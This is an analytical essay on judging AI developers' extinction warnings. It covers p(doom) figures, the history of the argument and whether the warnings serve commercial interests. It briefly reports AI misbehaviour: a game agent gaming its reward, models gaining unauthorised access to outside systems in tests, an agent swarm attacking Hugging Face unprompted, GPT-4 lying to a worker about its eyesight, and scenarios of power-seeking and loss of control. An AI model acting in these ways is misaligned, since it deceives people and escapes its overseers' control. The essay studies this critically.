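# Judging AI developers' warnings of human extinction: the speakers, the argument and the mainstream view

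## The dispute and how a warning can be judged

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence say that it could lead to human extinction, and they continue to build it. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own success depends in large part on building the best frontier models, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Risks of all kinds fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In an earlier draft, which leaked in September, Anthropic set out plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk'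 to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It also conceded in that draft that competition pushes it to keep releasing more capable models, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*, which cited Reuters. Few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their own product could pose such risks to humanity, according to a Reuters account relayed in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

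Some people take the developers' warnings for candour and others for salesmanship. Current Affairs made its objection in the title of an article, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. City AM reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* that the British politician Darren Jones had written to the UN secretary-general, saying that the debate ran from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" and that governments must step in either way. Governments can perhaps act without settling the matter, but a reader who wants to know what to believe has to separate two questions that the dispute over hype confuses. The first is whether the people who give the warning mean it and are in a position to know. The second is whether AI could kill everyone.

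### The basic terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their warnings mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the concept, which they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology*.

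Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a harmless case in which developers rewarded an agent for scoring points in a racing game, expecting it to win the race. The agent instead learned to go round in circles collecting points. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. Misalignment alone does not cause loss of control, since the developers of the racing agent could switch it off.

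An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For example, a worldwide dictatorship that AI surveillance made impossible to overthrow would count even if everybody survived.

A person's p(doom) is their subjective probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The expression seems to have begun in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. People who quote a figure often leave out the outcome, the time span, or whether they assume that someone builds superintelligence. These omissions matter because one person can hold several estimates that could each be called their p(doom). In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a probability of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that most people would die.

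### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

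Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher, set out to create that machine, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up AI development. He then came to think that a superintelligent system might be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger instead. Much of the argument took shape in essays and comments on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

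The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much larger readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had earlier co-edited a 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks, for which Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI. The best-known example in *Superintelligence* is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. Without any malice, it takes resources from every other use and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because it cannot make paper clips once it is switched off.

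Several founders of the leading laboratories knew this literature well. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered questions about AI risk on LessWrong in 2011. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote a post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, describe private conversations with founders in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*. They say they told Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to scale AI systems up. This is their own account. Amodei later left OpenAI with other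 researchers worried about safety, and they founded Anthropic in 2021.

The argument is decades older than the companies, which counts against the common suspicion that they made it up to sell their shares. But its age also means that a frontier developer and a LessWrong writer who agree are not fully independent witnesses, since both may have learned of the danger from the same few texts. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the press asked remarkably little about where the claims came from when two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon (who was resigning) and Evan Hubinger, repeated them in September 2026.

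### Testimony and argument

A warning can serve as testimony or as argument. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is testimony. Relying on it means trusting Hubinger, so there is reason to ask whether he is sincere, whether he knows things that outsiders do not, and whether his position biases him. Good's reasoning about machines that design machines is an argument, and its strength depends on its premises, regardless of who makes it or what they earn.

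Probabilities can obscure this distinction, because a number looks like the result of a calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". An insurer can calculate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction through AI has no comparable set of past cases. A p(doom) with no method behind it is therefore still testimony. Some people who give such figures admit this. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, recently called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

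How far should testimony move a listener? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before it × P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it is not)

For illustration, a listener might start with a 5% belief that the world is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. If a company would be just as likely to issue its warning in a safe world as in a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 5%. If the warning is three times as likely in the dangerous world, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%. A second, independent witness of the same quality would bring them to 9 to 19, or about 32%, but one who only repeats what the first had read would leave the listener at 14%. Developers and LessWrong writers fall between these two cases. They have read much of the same material, but the developers' staff also see systems that outsiders cannot.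 Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, relaying an Axios report, describes OpenAI and Anthropic employees who are worried by unreleased models they have seen themselves.

The same rule shows why it is a mistake to dismiss a warning because the speaker profits from it. Imagine an investor who reads that Anthropic could raise as much as $100 billion, decides that the talk of extinction is meant to make the product look powerful, and concludes that AI is harmless. The investor may well be right about the motive. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings can double as advertising. But a commercial motive, however strong, only moves the ratio towards 1, which takes the listener back to 5%, not to zero. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to the same leap, from "the heads of these labs are liars" to the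 belief that AI could not pose a severe threat. They are right about the logic, though they are not neutral either, since they have a book to sell and their institute relies on donations.

Two other common replies also do not show that the danger is any smaller. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. This objection concerns priorities, and a distracting claim can still be true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) observes that people have repeatedly expected technology to destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and now AI, and that civilisation is still here. That record is a fair reason to suspect a habit of mind, but it is a poor guide to extinction in particular, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast.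 The article also acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs a separate assessment.

The opposite mistake is to accept the warning because experts give it. PJ Media's *AI Companies Are Building Models They Barely Understand and Can't Control* (2026), an opinion column, argues that when so many developers and safety experts speak of an existential threat, "we have no choice but to listen". Listening is sensible, but the number of experts is no substitute for their reasons. People who train AI models know a lot about how present models behave, but that doesn't mean they know how a superintelligence would behave, or how governments and armies would respond to one. Safety teams are also self-selected, since people who find extinction plausible have more reason to join them. Equally eminent researchers in the field disagree. Hinton thinks the risk is serious, while Yann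 LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of an unstoppable takeover is overblown.

The sceptics have interests as well. LeCun's former employer sells AI. Brookings, which argued in 2025 that policymakers should put more urgent harms first, discloses that Meta is one of its donors. It says donations do not influence its findings. A reader who gives Anthropic's warnings less weight because of its interests should discount the sceptics' arguments to the same degree.

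### An order of judgement

The first thing to do with a warning is to fix what the speaker claimed, because claims change as people pass them on. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) credits a "whistleblower" at Anthropic with a more than 10% chance of extinction by 2030. Hubinger had said "within the next decade". The earlier date resembles Coxon's, who had written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and had given no percentage. The newspaper seems to have joined one man's number to the other man's deadline. The difference is not small: if a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4% of it would fall in the first four. (Hubinger did not say that it was spread evenly.)

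The speaker's motive and conduct come next, because they affect how far the speaker can be trusted. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some speakers the warnings may be partly a marketing strategy. People's actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their words, especially when they lose money or position by acting. But even if motive and conduct are both beyond doubt, they show only that the speaker believes the warning.

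The premises need to be tested one at a time, because an argument with several steps can fail at any of them. The next step is to look at how real AI systems behave and ask which premise each observation supports. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Mills reports that the company also said it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These statements are evidence that developers struggle to contain their models, but much weaker evidence that models acquire goals of their own, which the LessWrong argument also requires.

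Other informed opinion comes last because most people with a view have heard the same arguments and read about the same incidents. A reader who starts from their opinions and then adds the arguments counts some of the evidence twice.

### Four meanings of "mainstream"

Both sides like to claim the mainstream, and they can do so because the word has no single meaning here.

The "mainstream view" may refer to the view of machine-learning researchers. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a public-affairs programme in Washington State, Aaron Scher of MIRI said that the median researcher in surveys by the project AI Impacts gives something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". MIRI has funded forecasting work through AI Impacts, although the survey respondents come from the wider field. Researchers understand the methods, but few have practice in forecasting. Their views also differ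 from those of the companies. Brookings contrasted an industry consensus that human-level AI will arrive within years with a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing approaches would achieve it. Those answers date from early 2025 or before, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

The mainstream may also mean forecasters, especially superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on existential risks, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at well under 1%, while the median AI specialist gave a figure several times higher. Nobody has shown that the superforecasters' skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

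The International AI Safety Report is an official scientific assessment, for which governments asked a large panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to review the evidence. It describes what researchers know and where they disagree, but does not give a p(doom). The lack of a number does not mean the risk is low.

Public opinion polls measure what people fear and which policies they would support, but they are not evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. They matter because, as Véliz told The Irish Times, the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions.

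## What AI developers have said, and how strong each claim is

Developers' warnings range from mass computer break-ins to the death of everyone, and news reports often fail to distinguish between them. Four features help to tell them apart. Every warning has an outcome, which may be extinction, loss of control, or a serious harm that most people would survive. The speaker may give a probability, or may say only that something "could" happen, which means just that it is possible. Some warnings also have a time span, and some have a condition, such as "without better alignment" (making AI systems pursue what people intend).

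Conditions are the easiest of the four to lose. Someone who says that a carelessly built superintelligence would kill everyone has not said how likely anyone is to build one carelessly. A listener who wants an overall probability has to multiply:

P(outcome) ≥ P(condition) × P(outcome, if the condition holds)

Multiplying the probability of the condition by the probability of the outcome given that condition yields a minimum, because the outcome might also come about in some other way. Someone who gives the condition a 10% chance and is 80% sure the outcome would follow is committed to at least an 8% chance of the outcome.

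### From 2015 to July 2026

In February 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he gave no probability or date. He ranked it above dangers that he thought were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus, because those seemed to him less likely to kill every human. "Greatest" therefore described the worst case, and a reader could agree with him while thinking it very unlikely.

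On May 30, 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI. So many people could sign partly because the sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Somebody who put the risk at one in a thousand could have signed in good faith. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* describes the firms as acknowledging extinction risks "comparable to nuclear war", but the signatories compared priorities, not the sizes of the risks.

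In 2025, Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The phrase is vague, but his long essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, suggests what it might cover. The essay sorts the dangers into five kinds: AI systems that act against people on their own, people who use AI for mass destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very fast change. Several of these could go very badly and still leave most people alive. If the 25% covers the same dangers, an unknown part of it is the chance of outcomes other than extinction.

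Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), written from an advance copy, presented Amodei's essay as a warning of imminent "real danger". His own wording is more guarded. He calls misalignment a real risk but rejects the idea that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and he thinks that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. That is broadly consistent with his earlier estimate of a 25% chance of disaster, but either remark read alone could make him seem much more pessimistic or optimistic than he is.

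In July 2026 hundreds of AI employees signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for a slowdown, and Amodei adopted the phrase two months later. Signing such a letter shows support for a policy but not how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, since someone could want a slowdown because of cyberattacks alone.

### September 2026

On September 6, before any of the Anthropic staff spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that internal results led him to expect that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces more capable AI. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He gave no probability and did not mention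 extinction. He wanted to prevent people from losing control of their future. But his prediction that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives" is stronger than most of the statements that followed, because it uses "will" rather than "could".

Two days later Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast", and that he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He was questioning the speed and did not predict any outcome.

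Jacob Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic a few hours after Clark, on September 8, and within two days the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This claim is only that other people believe extinction is possible. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check this, although Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) lends it some support. Its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the two companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked".

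Coxon also predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and gain real power and resources, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they work under, not fake. He told Axios, in an interview published as *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared it would have to cut corners later. (He left before his Anthropic shares vested, which bears on his sincerity.) So his charge of irresponsibility depends largely on a forecast of how companies behave in a race. According to CTech, he has argued that preventing such a race may eventually take a temporary ban on improving the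 models' capabilities.

More senior people had already made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, according to another article in Fortune (2026).

Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The Next Web reported this as an admission that the company "is not on a path to finding one", which is stronger than Hubinger's wording, since "not clearly" leaves open that it might be.

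A second Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. If he is right about seniority, the alarm is less likely to come mainly from impressionable junior staff. He offered no survey to show that senior staff worry more, though a company could easily run one.

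### Christiano's statement

On September 9 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, announced that he was joining its board. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, explained that he had joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and that he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) is the most carefully worded of the September warnings. Christiano writes that AI may soon automate AI research, which could set off a rapid rise in capabilities. He also writes that developers train their agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If someone builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could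 die". In a footnote, he puts the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these numbers express his beliefs and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates.

Christiano's "I expect" is consistent with his "15%" because only the first is conditional on someone building superintelligence without better alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that he puts the chance of losing control at 75% if that happens, and sees no other way to lose it. His 15% would then imply a 20% chance that somebody builds such a system within three years (0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15). The two figures in the footnote also imply that he expects the risk to grow after the first year, since a steady 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years.

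He sounded different in 2023, when he told an interviewer that the most likely way for people to die was "not A.I. comes out of the blue and kills everyone" and described a society that could no longer do without AI (Fortune, 2023). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) calls him a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. A change of mind by a relative optimist is more informative than another warning from someone who has always been alarmed. However, his 2026 numbers do not measure how far he moved, because his 2023 estimate of a 46% chance of a spoiled future covered the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, whenever that happens.

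### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage would grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards. This is a clear warning about the near term, but not a warning of extinction. Amodei also set out a three-step plan and committed Anthropic to the first step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

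The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said this meant making development "slower than it otherwise could be", not stopping it, according to an Associated Press report in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Neither reply included an estimate.

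### The council hearing and the Palisade interviews

Coxon testified before the New York City Council on October 5. He said that "on the current path" it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this "could end in human extinction". He therefore put the probability of losing control above half, but said only that extinction could follow. He gave no date in the quoted sentence, although The Indian Express introduced his testimony as a repeat of his warnings about extinction by the end of the decade.

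Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, comparing it to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

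The interviews prove that such views exist at more than one company, but they cannot show how common those views are. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 by the time of SMARTmania's article. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company.

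### Eight statements compared

| Speaker and date | Outcome | Probability | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Extinction | None | None | None |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None in Axios' account | None in Axios' account |
| Coxon, September 8, 2026 | Everyone dies | "Could" | By the end of the decade | None |
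| Hubinger, September 2026 | Everyone dies | Over 10% | Next decade | None |
| Christiano, September 9, 2026 (footnote) | Irreversible loss of control | 4%; 15% | One year; three years | None |
| Christiano, same statement (main text) | Permanent loss of control, then perhaps most people's deaths | "I expect"; "could" | None | Superintelligence without more robust alignment |
| Amodei, September 12, 2026 | Botnet takes over the internet | "Could" | 6 to 12 months | A more capable swarm, as misaligned as July's |
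| Coxon, October 5, 2026 | Loss of control, perhaps extinction | Over 50%; "could" | None | "On the current path" |

Reporters most often equate the second and fourth rows. After quoting Hubinger's figure, Axios wrote that influential people had echoed his position for years, and listed Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction, Musk's "as high as 20%" and Amodei's 25%. Amodei's figure covers more outcomes than extinction, so although the list makes him look the most pessimistic, his probability of extinction could be below Hubinger's.

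Similarly, Semafor quoted Christiano's "Most people could die" under a headline about human extinction and left out the condition that came before it. The death of most people would also fall short of extinction. A catastrophe that killed six billion would be the worst event in history, but about two billion people would survive.

Christiano's 15% and Hubinger's 10% can't be ranked either, and one person could hold both estimates, because they cover different outcomes and time spans. Loss of control is the broader outcome, which should raise its probability, but three years is the shorter span, which should lower it.

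Amodei has since objected to treating such figures as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. An overall estimate of 25% is compatible with this if it averages over the choices people might make, but the average alone doesn't show how much those choices change the risk. For example, a 5% risk in a careful world and a 45% risk in a careless one average to 25% if both worlds are equally likely.

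### Companies and their employees

Every probability in the table comes from an individual, and the companies' official texts contain none. In its prospectus, which investors can hold it to, Anthropic warns of existential risks but does not estimate their likelihood. The Next Web stresses that Hubinger gave a personal figure, not a company forecast, and that Anthropic had not responded as a company to Coxon's resignation at the time of writing. It is therefore wrong to report that "Anthropic puts the risk of extinction above 10%", even though the head of one of its main safety teams does.

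At the council hearing, the companies' representatives spoke for their employers. Asked whether anyone could quantify the risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance of something catastrophic was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer also said that developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep it under control. This standard is stricter than anything Hubinger wrote, but Dwyer gave no estimate of the risk. Anthropic's Logan Graham said that getting AI wrong "has real consequences, for individuals, institutions, public trust". Three weeks later Anthropic told investors about existential risks, so even official language varies with the audience.

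Coxon would attribute the gap between official and private language to caution in front of the press. A simpler explanation, compatible with his, is that a company employs thousands of people who disagree, so it has no single p(doom) to publish. Senior staff also blur the line between official and personal statements. Pachocki's essay appeared on OpenAI's website, but under his own name and in the first person. Amodei publishes on a personal site, but when he writes that Anthropic commits to something, he speaks as its chief executive. A reader can sensibly treat such commitments as the company's and the forecasts around them as the author's.

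### Developers who disagree

Several of the industry's best-known figures reject the warnings, each on different grounds.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, makes two main arguments against the extinction warnings. He says language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly, so making them larger will not produce superintelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and a machine would have it only if somebody built it in. He has said AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction. The first argument mainly affects when superintelligence might arrive, since LeCun himself is trying to reach human-level AI by another method. It also loses some force if present systems can help researchers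 find that method. The second argument, if correct, would remove the most feared outcome no matter when superintelligence arrives.

In 2015, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem, even if real, was too far off to work on. He has also accused large companies of stoking the fear for commercial reasons. Amodei has held a related view about timing. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that it makes sense now.

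Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2017 that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". In 2025 he made it Meta's goal to give everyone a personal superintelligence, and acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. So his disagreement with Hubinger is about how hard those concerns are to manage. He has offered no probability of his own.

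Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells frontier developers most of their chips. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that anyone who wants to develop it safely should do so in the open. The Indian Express reports that he and President Trump dismissed the September warnings as trivial and a "hoax", but does not make clear who used which word. Openness would let more people find faults in a model, but Huang's remark does not address Christiano's worry about a system that nobody can correct once it is running.

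## Do the warnings serve the companies' interests?

Andrew Ng accuses AI companies of stoking fear for commercial reasons. He told a conference in New Delhi in October 2026 that talk of extinction brings companies publicity, convinces investors that the technology is powerful, and helps persuade regulators to block free competing models, according to NDTV Profit (2026). He also warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it" when something goes wrong. Other critics add that the talk draws attention away from harm that AI already does. A reader can accept one of these charges and reject the rest. Evidence for one may also count against another because, for example, a company that frightens regulators into action may frighten its customers too.

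The fact that a company profits from a warning doesn't prove that it would give the same warning if there were no danger. Makers of smoke alarms profit from warnings about fire, and fire is a real danger. Judging the companies' motives further requires asking what they would do differently if they were giving the warnings for profit.

### Advertising

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, jokes that the warnings work as advertising because an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

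If companies use danger as advertising, their accounts of dangerous behaviour should make the models look more capable than they are. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's testing and failures, describes how GPT-4 persuaded an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The system card left out the testers' prompts and interventions, so the model seemed to have acted more independently than it had. OpenAI volunteered this story, and others have retold it since. This supports the critics, but it is one omission in one document, and the same system card also described the model's tendency to make things up, which makes it look less capable.

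Companies' paid advertising is evidence against the charge that the warnings serve their interests. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. In those he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. So when companies control the message, they sell convenience. This is consistent with Serazio's view that the warnings establish that the technology is powerful while the commercials make it acceptable. He may be right, but then few kinds of advertising could count against the charge.

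Some critics suspect that the companies, or their allies, stage the warnings. In a partisan opinion column, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) points to reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Jacob Coxon after he resigned from Anthropic. The firm's involvement suggests planning, but a sincere whistleblower would also want to be heard, and Anthropic would be unlikely to pay for the slogan "gambling with our lives".

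### Investors

Much of the evidence that warnings are meant for investors concerns timing. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their calls for limits on AI in June 2026, the same month they announced that they had filed preliminary papers for stock-market listings. NDTV Profit reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of these listings. However, The Star also says that the proposals were not new, and that OpenAI had been calling since 2023 for an international authority with power to limit the growth of AI capability. Both companies raise money so often that almost any warning they publish will come close to a round of fundraising.

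Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because the company wrote it for investors. If warnings of extinction attract capital, Anthropic should have emphasized them there. Its risk section is long, but that may be for legal reasons. Mills puts it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* puts it at 93 pages, against 38 for SpaceX. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and a full list also protects them from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't told. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common.

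Most of those pages are about other things. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the extinction argument seriously, read the filing closely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and tries to sound "as much as possible like a normal company". He thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot". Ng's charge would lead one to expect nearly the opposite. Mowshowitz isn't neutral, since almost any corporate document would seem too calm to someone as worried as he is, but he has no reason to help Anthropic look less alarmist than it is.

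The founders' letter in the same filing fits Ng's charge better. It says of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents the danger as a result of AI's power. Mint reports that Anthropic presents its own listing as a step towards reducing the risks, which would give investors who fear AI a reason to buy the shares.

The alarm evidently didn't drive investors away from Anthropic. Six days after Coxon's resignation, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that several sources still expected the company to go public in 2026, and Wilcox puts its value at the listing at roughly $1.5 trillion. This doesn't show that the alarm attracted investors, though. Anthropic's revenue had risen by 1,300% in a year, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), and that growth could explain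 much of the enthusiasm on its own.

Some investors reportedly even want less of this talk. The computer scientist Cal Newport has written that these investors privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers, according to The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026). This is weak evidence, because the investors are unnamed and a marketing firm runs the site.

### Rules that burden rivals

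Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's leading firms shape rules to their own advantage. In Ng's version of the accusation, a company spends billions of dollars training a model, and then somebody else publishes one free on the internet. If the company can persuade governments that free models are dangerous, it gets rid of a competitor. Wilcox makes the same accusation against Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and has cast suspicion on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run.

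A rule can hurt a company's rivals without mentioning them. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for a safety audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would lose half. To establish regulatory capture, a critic would have to show that companies support rules whose costs fall mainly on small or open developers and resist rules whose costs fall on themselves.

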